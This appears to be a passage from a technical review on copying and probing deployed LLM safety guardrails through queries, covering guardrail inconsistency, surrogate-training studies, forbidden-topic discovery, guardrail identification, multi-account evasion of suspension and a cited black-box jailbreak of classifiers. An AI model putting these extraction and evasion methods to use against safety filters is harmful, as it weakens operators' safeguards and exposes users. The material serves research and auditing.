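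GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models three times, using a tool that ran its code and returned the model's predictions for any invented patients it chose. It then wrote a surrogate, a formula meant to reproduce those predictions. On average, the surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for simpler formulas fitted by an analyst. The scores were log-odds, which are zero at a risk of 50% and rise with risk. The surrogates' average error was 0.126, or about three percentage points of risk for a patient near 50%. They were least accurate for the neural networks, where they accounted for 94.1% of the variation. Liu and Yang also ran the test on two of the networks with the weights available, which made almost no difference.

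GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds of flaw, so the result doesn't show how well it would find other kinds.

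It also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% failed a test that the two had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described a real effect that was too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. An auditor who used a language model to examine a guardrail would face the same difficulty, but could check many of the reports with a few more queries.

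The study also illustrates that copying a rule doesn't tell you whether the rule is right. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models, such as two symptoms that together raised the predicted risk more than expected. Only 11% of these held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs. A faithful copy of a model, including a guardrail, reproduces its mistakes and the accidental patterns it picked up in training.

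GPT-6 Astra made a median of 12 calls to the tool per run, but the number of calls is a poor measure of query complexity here. One call could request predictions for thousands of patients, and Liu and Yang don't report how many predictions the model requested in total. Each prediction was also a precise number, which can give far more information than a guardrail's one-bit verdict. As explained earlier, d + 1 exact scores are enough to copy a logistic regression with d features.

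The tool also accepted any combination of 25 named inputs, and the instructions explained what each one meant and which kind of model produced the scores. Someone copying a chatbot's guardrail doesn't know which features it uses and can change them only by rewriting text. The planted flaws were fairly easy to come across, since even the rarest changed the predictions for about 1% of patients and most affected more than 10%. A guardrail exception triggered by one exact phrase would affect almost no ordinary messages, and the study gives no evidence that a language model could find it without a clue to the phrase.

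## How LLM guardrails depart from the assumptions

The query bounds assume that the target gives every input one fixed, clear answer and belongs to a known class of rules. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that guard models usually give the same verdict on a repeated prompt, but are much less consistent when the wording changes or harmless text surrounds the prompt. This inconsistency makes copying harder than random variation between identical queries would, because repeating the query doesn't correct it.

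### Repeating the same prompt

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran guard models and general LLMs acting as guardrails five times each on up to 1,400 prompts. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it, which makes an LLM always pick the likeliest token rather than choose with some randomness. Across the five runs, the standard deviation of a system's accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points.

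An LLM's individual verdicts can change between runs even when its totals stay similar. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), which is not about guardrails, GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions. It kept 493 records the first time and 509 the second, but the two runs disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3%.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) examined individual prompts, though it studied refusals by the main model. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds at each temperature. Another LLM labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once on 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0, and on 13% to 24% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat too high because the labelling was noisy. The changes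 clustered in certain subjects. For one model, 89% of copyright requests got unstable answers, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did.

Most of the variation comes from sampling. When LLMs graded essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which LLM judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

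The variation that remains at temperature 0 comes largely from how servers do arithmetic. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then gives slightly different totals, which can change a close decision. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed with batching. 22 changed again with standard software, and none did with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. Such changes are rare. Kadadekar put the rate at about 0.16% for three small models, after a manual review in which most of the apparent cases were rejected.

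The formula for majority votes uses a single probability p for all prompts, but p varies greatly between real prompts. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked GPT-4.1 to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages. It refused "History of abortion" in all 100 tries, "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 and "Skilled worker" in none. In the 17-query run on the "ab" filter, a p of 0.75 would require 47 repetitions of each query. A learner can use fewer by saving most of its repetitions for prompts whose first few answers differ.

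*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how many repetitions were enough in practice. Two LLM judges compared pairs of answers, chosen to be similar in quality, 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, and it took 11 repetitions to recover the majority verdict with 95% probability. Even with such similar answers, the judges gave the same verdict every time on about 30% of the questions.

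If a guardrail gives the same verdict every time, a majority vote over repeated queries will reproduce its mistakes. ShieldGemma-2B, for example, caught only 18.3% of the harmful prompts in Waibl and colleagues' test, with almost no variation between runs.

### Changing the words

If a guardrail's verdict depended only on what a message meant, a learner could test one phrasing of each request and skip the rest. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on six open guard models that score the safety of an LLM's answer from 0 to 1. They had a small LLM paraphrase each answer and discard paraphrases that changed its meaning. They then counted the answers for which at least one paraphrase got the opposite verdict:

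| Score of the original answer | Answers with at least one changed verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 (clearly safe) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24% to 83% |
| 0 to 0.25 (clearly unsafe) | 36% to 75% |

One model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, so it would have blocked a polite refusal. The figures in the bottom row are probably rough, since values like exactly 50% and 75% suggest that few answers fell into that group. The small LLM may also have failed to detect some paraphrases that changed the meaning. But the difference from the top row is too large for either problem to explain.

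Edits that carry no meaning have a smaller effect. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine LLMs judge safety, toxicity and other qualities, mostly on texts chosen because they were hard to classify. The researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. On average, each judge changed its verdict 2% to 9% of the time.

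Translation can change which subjects a model refuses even when the overall refusal rate stays the same. Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same Wikipedia pages in English and Chinese. In each language, it refused about 31% of the pages on subjects sensitive in China. Its refusals in English mostly concerned freedom of speech and liberalism, while those in Chinese mostly concerned the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

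These results imply that the implemented rule is much larger than the stated policy. Suppose a policy distinguishes 1,000 kinds of request, each with 50 phrasings, and the guardrail gives 5% of phrasings the wrong verdict. If nothing predicts which ones, an exact copy takes 50,000 queries. If the errors were independent, taking the majority verdict on three random phrasings of each kind would recover the stated policy with an error rate of about 0.7%, using 3,000 queries. The errors are unlikely to be fully unpredictable or fully independent, because a guard model's mistakes follow from features of the text that another model could learn.

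The wording hardly matters for clearly safe messages, which make up most traffic, so these mistakes would barely lower a surrogate's fidelity there.

Guard models may become more consistent. Pinneri and Louizos retrained guard models to give paraphrases similar scores, which cut the larger Granite Guardian model's average rate of changed verdicts from 28% to 9%. They report that the gains carry over to unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk. But their figures show that in those styles, this model's verdicts changed more often after retraining for both clearly safe and ambiguous answers.

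### Updates and written policies

A provider can change a guardrail without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how the model is delivered, from product drift, in which the provider serves a different model under the same name. Neither change is visible in the response. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that providers update weights, safety policies and servers without changing the interface, and *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that published evaluations may then describe a system that is no longer running.

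Waibl and colleagues compared their results with those of a single run about six months earlier. Of 22 systems, 17 had detection rates for harmful prompts within two percentage points of the earlier ones. Most of the larger differences came from changes in the researchers' own software. But Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 7.8 points more harmful answers and wrongly flagged 20.3% of harmless prompts, up from 16.0%, most likely because of a vendor update. GPT-5.2 caught 4.3 points fewer harmful prompts, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

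Changes to the underlying models are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked the token probabilities of 189 LLM services hourly for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. A small shift in probabilities may not change any verdict, but some changes are large. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a version of GPT-4o with a fixed date in its name evaluated another model's behaviour. An effect that was strong in May 2026 was absent from all eight reruns in June.

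Dai and colleagues also found unannounced changes. GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks of August 2025. A topic covers about ten pages, so this was roughly four more refusals, and the system normally sent each page only once per date. Chance could explain some of the rise, since GPT-4.1 does not always respond the same way to the same page. It refused one page in 75 of 100 tries. The researchers describe OpenAI's moderation endpoint as constant between public updates, yet they count 92 pages, or 3%, that it flagged on some dates and not on others. These two findings are consistent only if an update fell within the study.

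Gradual drift of this size barely affects a learner. If GPT-5.2's verdicts changed on 4.3% of harmful prompts evenly over 180 days, a learner collecting 2,000 answers in two days would see a change on about 0.05% of them. The true share of changed verdicts could be several times higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Even then, the effect would be small.

Sudden replacement is a bigger problem. Some guardrails, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and the newer guard model in *AdaGuard* (2026), take a written policy as input, so an operator can make such a replacement just by editing that policy.

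The implemented rule doesn't always change when the operator edits the policy, though. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took content that broke a rule in the supplied policy and deleted that rule, so that the content became acceptable. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to follow supplied policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. But when *LPG* only shuffled the list of rules, 66% to 89% of verdicts stayed the same on average, depending on the model. A learner's old answers can therefore still match the guardrail after the operator deletes a rule, and become outdated when the operator reorders the list.

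Replacing the model behind a policy also changes the rule. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), different models applied the same written policy to the same posts. The models mostly agreed, but switching from Gemma 4 to Gemini 3.5 moved many posts from "threat" to "rude", and a few to "safe".

Operators can track changes to a guardrail's policy. The system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) logs the policy version behind every decision, which outsiders don't see, and records where a trial policy disagrees with the active one.

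### Queries that affect later answers

In the theorems, a query never changes the answer to a later one. An LLM that reads the whole conversation can break this assumption. *Jagged Judges* challenged each LLM judge's verdict for up to ten turns. With scripted challenges, such as a claim that three reviewers disagreed, the judges changed their verdicts 25% to 71% of the time. When another LLM wrote the challenges, the judges changed their verdicts 62% to 91% of the time, and where the correct verdict was known, most changes were for the worse.

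Conversation history does not affect guardrails that check each message separately. If a guardrail also uses earlier messages, a learner can start a new conversation for every query, and the standard bounds then apply. To copy the guardrail's behaviour in long conversations as well, the learner has to treat each whole conversation as one input, which makes the set of possible inputs far larger.

Starting a new conversation doesn't help an attacker if the operator keeps a record of each account. Yao and colleagues propose that operators look for suspicious sequences of queries and withhold the answers or make them less precise. There is little public evidence on how often operators do this or suspend accounts for suspicious queries.

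The cost of a suspension rule is easy to calculate, however. Suppose the operator closes an account at its b-th block. The answers to q queries can then form at most

1 + q + C(q, 2) + … + C(q, b)

different patterns, where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose which i queries get blocked. A learner with one account needs at least as many patterns as there are candidate rules. For the earlier filter that blocks messages above one of 1,000 possible lengths, this minimum is achievable:

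| Account closes at | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| First block | 999 |
| Second block | 45 |
| Third block | 19 |
| Never | 10 |

A learner that can be blocked only once has to test lengths one at a time, in increasing order. Using more accounts recovers most of the lost efficiency. In the L* run on the "ab" filter, eight of the 17 queries were blocked, so the learner would need three accounts if the operator closed each one at its third block.

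### Blocks, refusals and partial answers

A refusal may come from the guardrail or from the main model, and the share from each varies widely. Zhang and colleagues put harmful requests into images and sent them to a model behind a guardrail that reads only text. The system refused 91 of 100 requests, and none of those refusals came from the guardrail. With a guardrail that also reads images, the system refused all 100, and the guardrail blocked 99 of them. An outsider who attributed every refusal to the guardrail would conclude that the two guardrails behave almost identically. When the requests were sent as disguised text, a text guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals.

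Outsiders can largely tell whether a guardrail blocked a prompt or the model itself refused it. Hackett and Garraghan separated blocks from refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. They also detected with 100% accuracy whether a system had a guardrail, and identified the kinds of content it was meant to block. The remaining errors could still matter to a learner that trusts every answer, as errors did in Ye and colleagues' experiment with random automata.

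Waibl and colleagues counted blocks by Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's safety filters as verdicts, because they could recognise these blocks from distinct signals in the response. They excluded written refusals, because declining to classify a prompt doesn't indicate whether it is harmful. Such refusals were common with gpt-oss-20b, which gave no readable verdict on about 20% of prompts. The number of missing verdicts ranged from 260 to 299 across identical runs, so repeating a query would recover some of them.

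Partial answers are harder to classify. Dai and colleagues found that newer models often summarise a text instead of repeating it, leave out passages, or stop partway through. When asked 100 times to repeat the page "Abortion", GPT-4.1 refused outright 88 times and failed to comply less explicitly the other 12. A learner that counted only apologies as refusals would record those 12 as allowed. The reasons given for refusals are also unreliable. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, but the model repeated more than 380 articles longer than one it had refused as too long.

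### Tokens, long inputs and the size of the rule

Any guardrail with a limit on input length is technically a finite automaton, because it can receive only finitely many inputs, but this has no practical use. *Persona Guardrail* reports speed tests with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow about 10^20,480 inputs of that length. The L* bound depends on how many of them the guardrail treats alike, which nobody knows for an LLM guardrail.

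*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence against some of the simpler classes. The researchers added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests, as an application does when it looks up documents for its model. Five guard models changed their verdicts on 3% to 24% of requests, or 11% on average, and 72% of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". Adding just one passage caused most of the effect. When the models judged answers instead of requests, the added passages changed 8% of verdicts.

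A word list or a list of forbidden combinations can't behave like this, because adding text never removes the forbidden part. Angluin's algorithm for forbidden combinations relies on that property when it removes features one at a time. On a guardrail like Llama Guard 4, which had the highest rate of changes, the algorithm could discard a relevant feature or keep an irrelevant one.

A learner could instead assume that the target is a neural network of known design. A guard model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(128 billion) possible settings, so the class is finite. About 1.8 trillion random labelled examples would then guarantee 95% fidelity with high probability, by the calculation used earlier for encryption keys. Collecting them at ten queries a second would take more than 5,000 years. The bound allows for every possible setting of the weights, nearly all of which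 would make a useless guard model, so it is little help in estimating how many queries a real copy needs.

Angluin's test on random samples needs no assumption about the class, so it can still check a finished surrogate if the guardrail's rule stays fixed during the test and its answers are clear.

| Assumption | What researchers measured | What still applies | Effect on the number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
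| Same prompt, same answer | Accuracy varies by at most 0.74 points at temperature 0; main models' refusals change on 13–24% of harmful prompts at temperature 1 | Majority votes | Raises it, up to tens of times for borderline prompts; but blocking rates also reveal how close a prompt is to the boundary, which can lower it |
| Same meaning, same answer | Paraphrasing changes verdicts on 36–75% of clearly unsafe answers and under 1% of clearly safe ones | Approximate learning; averaging over phrasings if errors are random | Raises it greatly for an exact copy, and slightly for the stated policy |
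| Fixed rule | 37 likely changes in 189 LLM services over four months; written policies can change at any time | The bound for gradual change | Hardly any for slow drift; raises it when the operator replaces the policy |
| Independent queries | Judges change 25–71% of verdicts under scripted challenges; little is known about suspensions | All bounds, if each query starts a new conversation and the operator keeps no record | Raises it if blocks lead to suspension, from 10 to as many as 999 in the length example |
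| Clear answers | Outsiders separate blocks from refusals with an F1 score of 98% | Results on missing and wrong answers | Raises it; a label naming the category of the block lowers it |
| Small, known class | Harmless passages change 11% of verdicts on harmful requests; the number of states is unknown | Tests on random samples | Raises it beyond any useful bound for an exact copy; leaves the cost of testing a surrogate unchanged |

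## Attempts to copy deployed LLM guardrails

Yao and colleagues reported in November 2025 that they had copied the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85 in query fees. Their study is the most direct published attempt to copy the guardrails of commercial systems, and no other team appears to have published a replication. The copies learned to tell most harmful requests from harmless ones, but Yao and colleagues didn't measure how often a copy and the original blocked the same prompts. Other researchers have pursued narrower goals, such as listing a model's forbidden topics or measuring a classifier's bias, and some of their results are easier to check.

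### How Yao and colleagues trained their surrogates

Each surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already refuses many harmful requests. Yao and colleagues used two collections of prompts. One contained jailbreaks, with 3,600 prompts for training and 400 for testing. The other contained prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions, with 4,200 for training and 800 for testing.

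The researchers trained the best surrogates with reinforcement learning. The surrogate answered a prompt, and the researchers asked the commercial system to grade the answer from 0 to 6, then used the grade as the reward. If the prompt was harmful, a firm refusal earned up to three points, and similarity to the answer the commercial system would have given earned up to three more. After each round, the method used a form of active learning: it selected the prompts on which the surrogate and the commercial system differed most and generated variations of them.

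The number of queries was probably much larger than the number of training prompts, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt and each answer needs its own grade. Yao and colleagues don't report a total, but their settings suggest 32 answers per update on each graphics card. Over 600 updates, that would be about 19,000 grades with one card, or 77,000 with all four of their cards. At $85 in total, each grade would cost between 0.1 and 0.4 cents. They mention the $85 while discussing ChatGPT and don't make clear whether it covers all three systems.

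### What the scores measured

The main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, which measures how often the surrogate's choices match the original's on single-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. It doesn't measure which prompts the models block. Chat models from different companies may agree on most such questions anyway, and Yao and colleagues don't report how well Llama matched the original before training.

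Two systems could also agree on every value question and still block very different prompts. In Mittal's tests, GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful prompts but 23% of linguistically altered versions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 66% and 14%. Rewording a request presumably doesn't change a model's values, so what it will refuse can't be predicted from its values alone.

Another test measured how well the surrogates separated malicious prompts from benign ones. Their accuracy was 84% to 90%, with a margin of error of two to four percentage points. The published figures are consistent with test sets in which exactly half the prompts were malicious, so it is possible to calculate how often the surrogates missed malicious prompts and how often they flagged benign ones. The table gives these rates for the jailbreak collection, along with toxicity scores from Llama Guard (lower is safer). The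 last column covers surrogates that Yao and colleagues trained on a plain sample of prompts, without searching for difficult ones.

| System copied | Malicious prompts the surrogate missed | Benign prompts it flagged | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, surrogate | Toxicity, plain-sample surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15% | 5% | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.254 |
| DeepSeek | 26.5% | 6% | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.290 |
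| Qwen3 | 25% | 6% | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.301 |

The mistakes in the table appear to be counted against the collections' own labels rather than the commercial systems' answers, so they measure accuracy, not fidelity. If ChatGPT also classified 90% of the prompts correctly, it could agree with its surrogate on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them, depending on how many mistakes they shared. Yao and colleagues could probably have counted the agreements without further queries, because they had already collected the systems' answers to score the toxicity of those answers.

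Judged by toxicity scores, the surrogates were much less safe than the originals on jailbreaks. ChatGPT's surrogate scored eight times as high as ChatGPT. The search for difficult prompts helped noticeably with ChatGPT but made almost no difference with the other two systems. The surrogates came closer to the originals on prompt injections. With GPT-4o as the judge, ChatGPT's surrogate scored slightly better than ChatGPT (0.470 versus 0.528, where lower is better). But two systems can have similar average scores and still fail on entirely different prompts.

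Much of what the surrogates learned may be general knowledge about harmful requests. Surrogates trained on jailbreaks classified 85% to 87% of the injection prompts correctly, and those trained on injections classified 80% to 84% of the jailbreak prompts correctly. Yao and colleagues could have tested whether a surrogate had learned ChatGPT's particular rule by also comparing it with DeepSeek. If the surrogate agreed with both systems equally often, it would have learned only what they have in common.

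There is also a problem with the measure of "learning progress", which Yao and colleagues define as

(original − base) / (surrogate − base).

Each term is a toxicity score, and "base" is presumably the score before training. Suppose the base is 0.30 and the original is 0.10. A surrogate at 0.25 gives a ratio of 4, and a better one at 0.15 gives 1.33, so the ratio should fall towards 1 as the surrogate improves. Yet for ChatGPT on prompt injections, the paper reports a rise from 0.73 after 120 iterations to 1.0 after 600.

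The fraction is probably inverted, but correcting that doesn't resolve everything. If the final scores of 0.528 and 0.470 belong to the same surrogate, neither the published fraction nor its reciprocal equals 1.0 for any base score between 0 and 1. Yao and colleagues don't report the base score, so readers can't recalculate the measure.

### Whether the copies were of guardrails

Yao and colleagues define a guardrail to include safety training inside the main model, so their target was effectively the whole system. They did not separately record when a guardrail blocked something. The rewards came from the system's grades of answers, and a system may give a refusal a high grade even if it would not refuse the same prompt itself.

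A grading request also puts the prompt in an unusual setting, and a guardrail's decision can depend heavily on the exact text it receives. Zhang and colleagues tested one text guardrail on 100 disguised harmful requests. It blocked 28 to 30 of them in the form an attacker would send, and 98 when it was given the plain requests behind them.

Some systems make guardrail blocks fairly easy to recognise. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counts error messages and canned replies as guardrail blocks, and all other refusals as the model's own. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek's API often returns an error with the message "Content Exists Risk". Someone copying DeepSeek's guardrail could record these errors as blocks and train a surrogate to predict them.

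Copying a system's ordinary answers may not reproduce its safety behaviour at all. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained surrogates on answers from Meditron, a medical model, using about 27.8 million tokens of queries and no separate safety signal. With more data, the surrogates' answers became more similar to Meditron's, but more of them were unsafe.

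### Listing topics and identifying known guardrails

A list of forbidden topics is much easier to obtain than a copy of the guardrail. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss, using an option that lets the user write the opening words of the model's answer. On Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data is public, the system found 31 of 36 known topics within 1,000 prompts. Rager and colleagues then applied it to Anthropic's Claude-Haiku and three open models. Without a complete list of a model's forbidden topics, nobody can calculate what share the search found.

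The study concerns refusals by the main model. A list of refused topics also leaves out most of the rule that determines what the model refuses. We can know that a model refuses some questions about weapons without knowing whether it will answer one about the history of gunpowder. Earlier measurements showed that whether a model refuses can also depend on how the question is worded.

If the operator uses a public guardrail, an outsider may only need to find out which one. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2026) presents AP-Test, a method that identified the guardrail with perfect accuracy in several scenarios. With four open-source candidates, two one-bit answers could in principle be enough to tell them apart. The outsider can then download the guardrail and run it as often as they like. This gives an exact copy only if the operator hasn't retrained the guardrail, changed its threshold or added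 other filters. The method also doesn't reveal the rules of a private guardrail that isn't among the candidates.

### Measuring bias with and without a faithful copy

Auditors often want to answer just one question about a classifier, and answering that question can take fewer queries than copying the classifier. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tested whether a toxicity classifier worked equally well on comments about different groups. For each group, they used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. They defined bias as the difference between two groups' AUCs.

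The classifier was a version of HateBERT, a hate-speech model, which they ran themselves. They had deliberately mislabelled some of its training data to create a gap of about 0.14. Their method looks for two surrogates that match all the scores collected so far to within 0.01, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two values. The method then queries the classifier on the comments where the two surrogates disagree most.

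Choosing queries carefully brought the average error below 0.02 with 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups and labels. The size of this difference is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for random sampling is 1,268 to 7,652 queries. For an error below 0.05, the figures were 80 and 452, so choosing queries carefully helped less when a larger error was acceptable.

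Hartmann and colleagues also trained an ordinary surrogate to imitate the classifier's scores. On average, it matched them well after a few hundred queries, but it needed about 500 to 750 to reproduce the gap between groups, which was what the auditors cared about. With fewer queries, it often got the direction of the bias right but the size badly wrong.

These query counts would probably be higher for a deployed guardrail. The classifier returned an exact score and always gave the same answer to the same input, while many products reveal only whether they blocked a message. The auditors also needed a collection of comments with known groups and correct labels. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from their biographies. The method took 340 queries to reach an error below 0.02, compared with 1,748 for random sampling, but its interval contained the true gap less often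 than it did for HateBERT. The method also needs an average of more than four hours on a graphics card per run.

### Matching verdicts without matching reasons

An auditor may want to know which words caused a block, and an attacker may want to predict the effect of changing them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied whether one language model can stand in for another for these purposes. They compared 11 models from four families, including GPT-4o, on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" or "no" in log-odds, then how much the log-odds changed when they removed one sentence at a time.

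Agreement between two models is given as r², which is 1 if a straight line predicts one model's numbers perfectly from the other's and 0 if it doesn't help at all. The median r² across pairs of models was 0.718 for their answers, 0.451 for the effects of removing a sentence, and 0.168 for the effects of removing a single word. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the text.

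Some of this difference comes from the mixture of questions. Two models can get a high r² on the answers just by separating the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. When the correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for removed sentences. When the correct answer was no, they were 0.407 and 0.429, so the difference disappeared. The same effect could make a guardrail copy look better than it is if the test prompts mix clearly harmful and clearly harmless ones.

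Chlenski and colleagues used existing models as surrogates, without training them to copy the target. When one sentence strongly supported the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, Qwen correctly identified the sentence that most affected GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other questions. A surrogate trained on a guardrail's own verdicts might match its reasons better. Anyone using a surrogate to explain a guardrail's decisions can check it in a similar way, by deleting parts of some blocked messages and submitting what remains to the guardrail.

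### What a few thousand queries can establish

Budgets of this size are common in experiments on copying models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of attempts to copy whole language models, uses a budget of 1,000 queries. One of its attacks starts from three questions and generates the other 997 using templates and follow-ups.

The theorems don't explain why a few thousand queries should be enough to copy a guardrail. Even 77,000 grades on Yao and colleagues' 13-value scale carry at most about 284,000 bits of information, too few to determine the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, which take up 128 billion bits. The surrogate has to rely mostly on what Llama had already learned about harmful requests, much as *Beyond Labeling Oracles* argued for other extraction attacks.

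Improving a copy's average fidelity can take many more queries. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) measured this for logistic regression, with surrogates trained only on random inputs and their labels. In theory, the disagreement rate should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of queries, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. The measured rates imply that this would take between 18 and 1,300 times as many queries on six of the seven datasets, and the disagreement rate fell faster on the seventh.

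Suppose a guardrail surrogate followed the square-root rule and disagreed with the original on 10% of prompts after 4,000 queries. It would need 400,000 queries to reach 1% and 40 million to reach 0.1%. At the prices estimated for Yao and colleagues' grades, the queries would cost roughly $400 to $1,800 for 1% and $44,000 to $177,000 for 0.1%. A real guardrail may follow a different curve, but the low cost of a rough copy doesn't imply that a precise one would also be cheap.

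Testing average fidelity takes far fewer queries. If a surrogate agreed with the guardrail on all of 400 random prompts, its true disagreement rate on prompts of that kind would be below 0.75% with 95% confidence. The surrogate could still disagree with the guardrail on up to 7,500 of every million messages, and those messages could all concern the same unusual subject.

If the guardrail has a special rule that affects one prompt in 10,000, a random training set of 3,600 prompts has a 70% chance of containing no example of it, and a test set of 400 has a 96% chance. If the rule affects only one prompt in a million, a 95% chance of seeing even one example takes about three million random queries, which would cost $3,300 to $13,300 at the same prices.

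Attackers who only want to evade a guardrail don't need this kind of assurance. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports an automated attack that got past the strongest deployed classifiers using only the block-or-allow bit, though it triggered many blocks.
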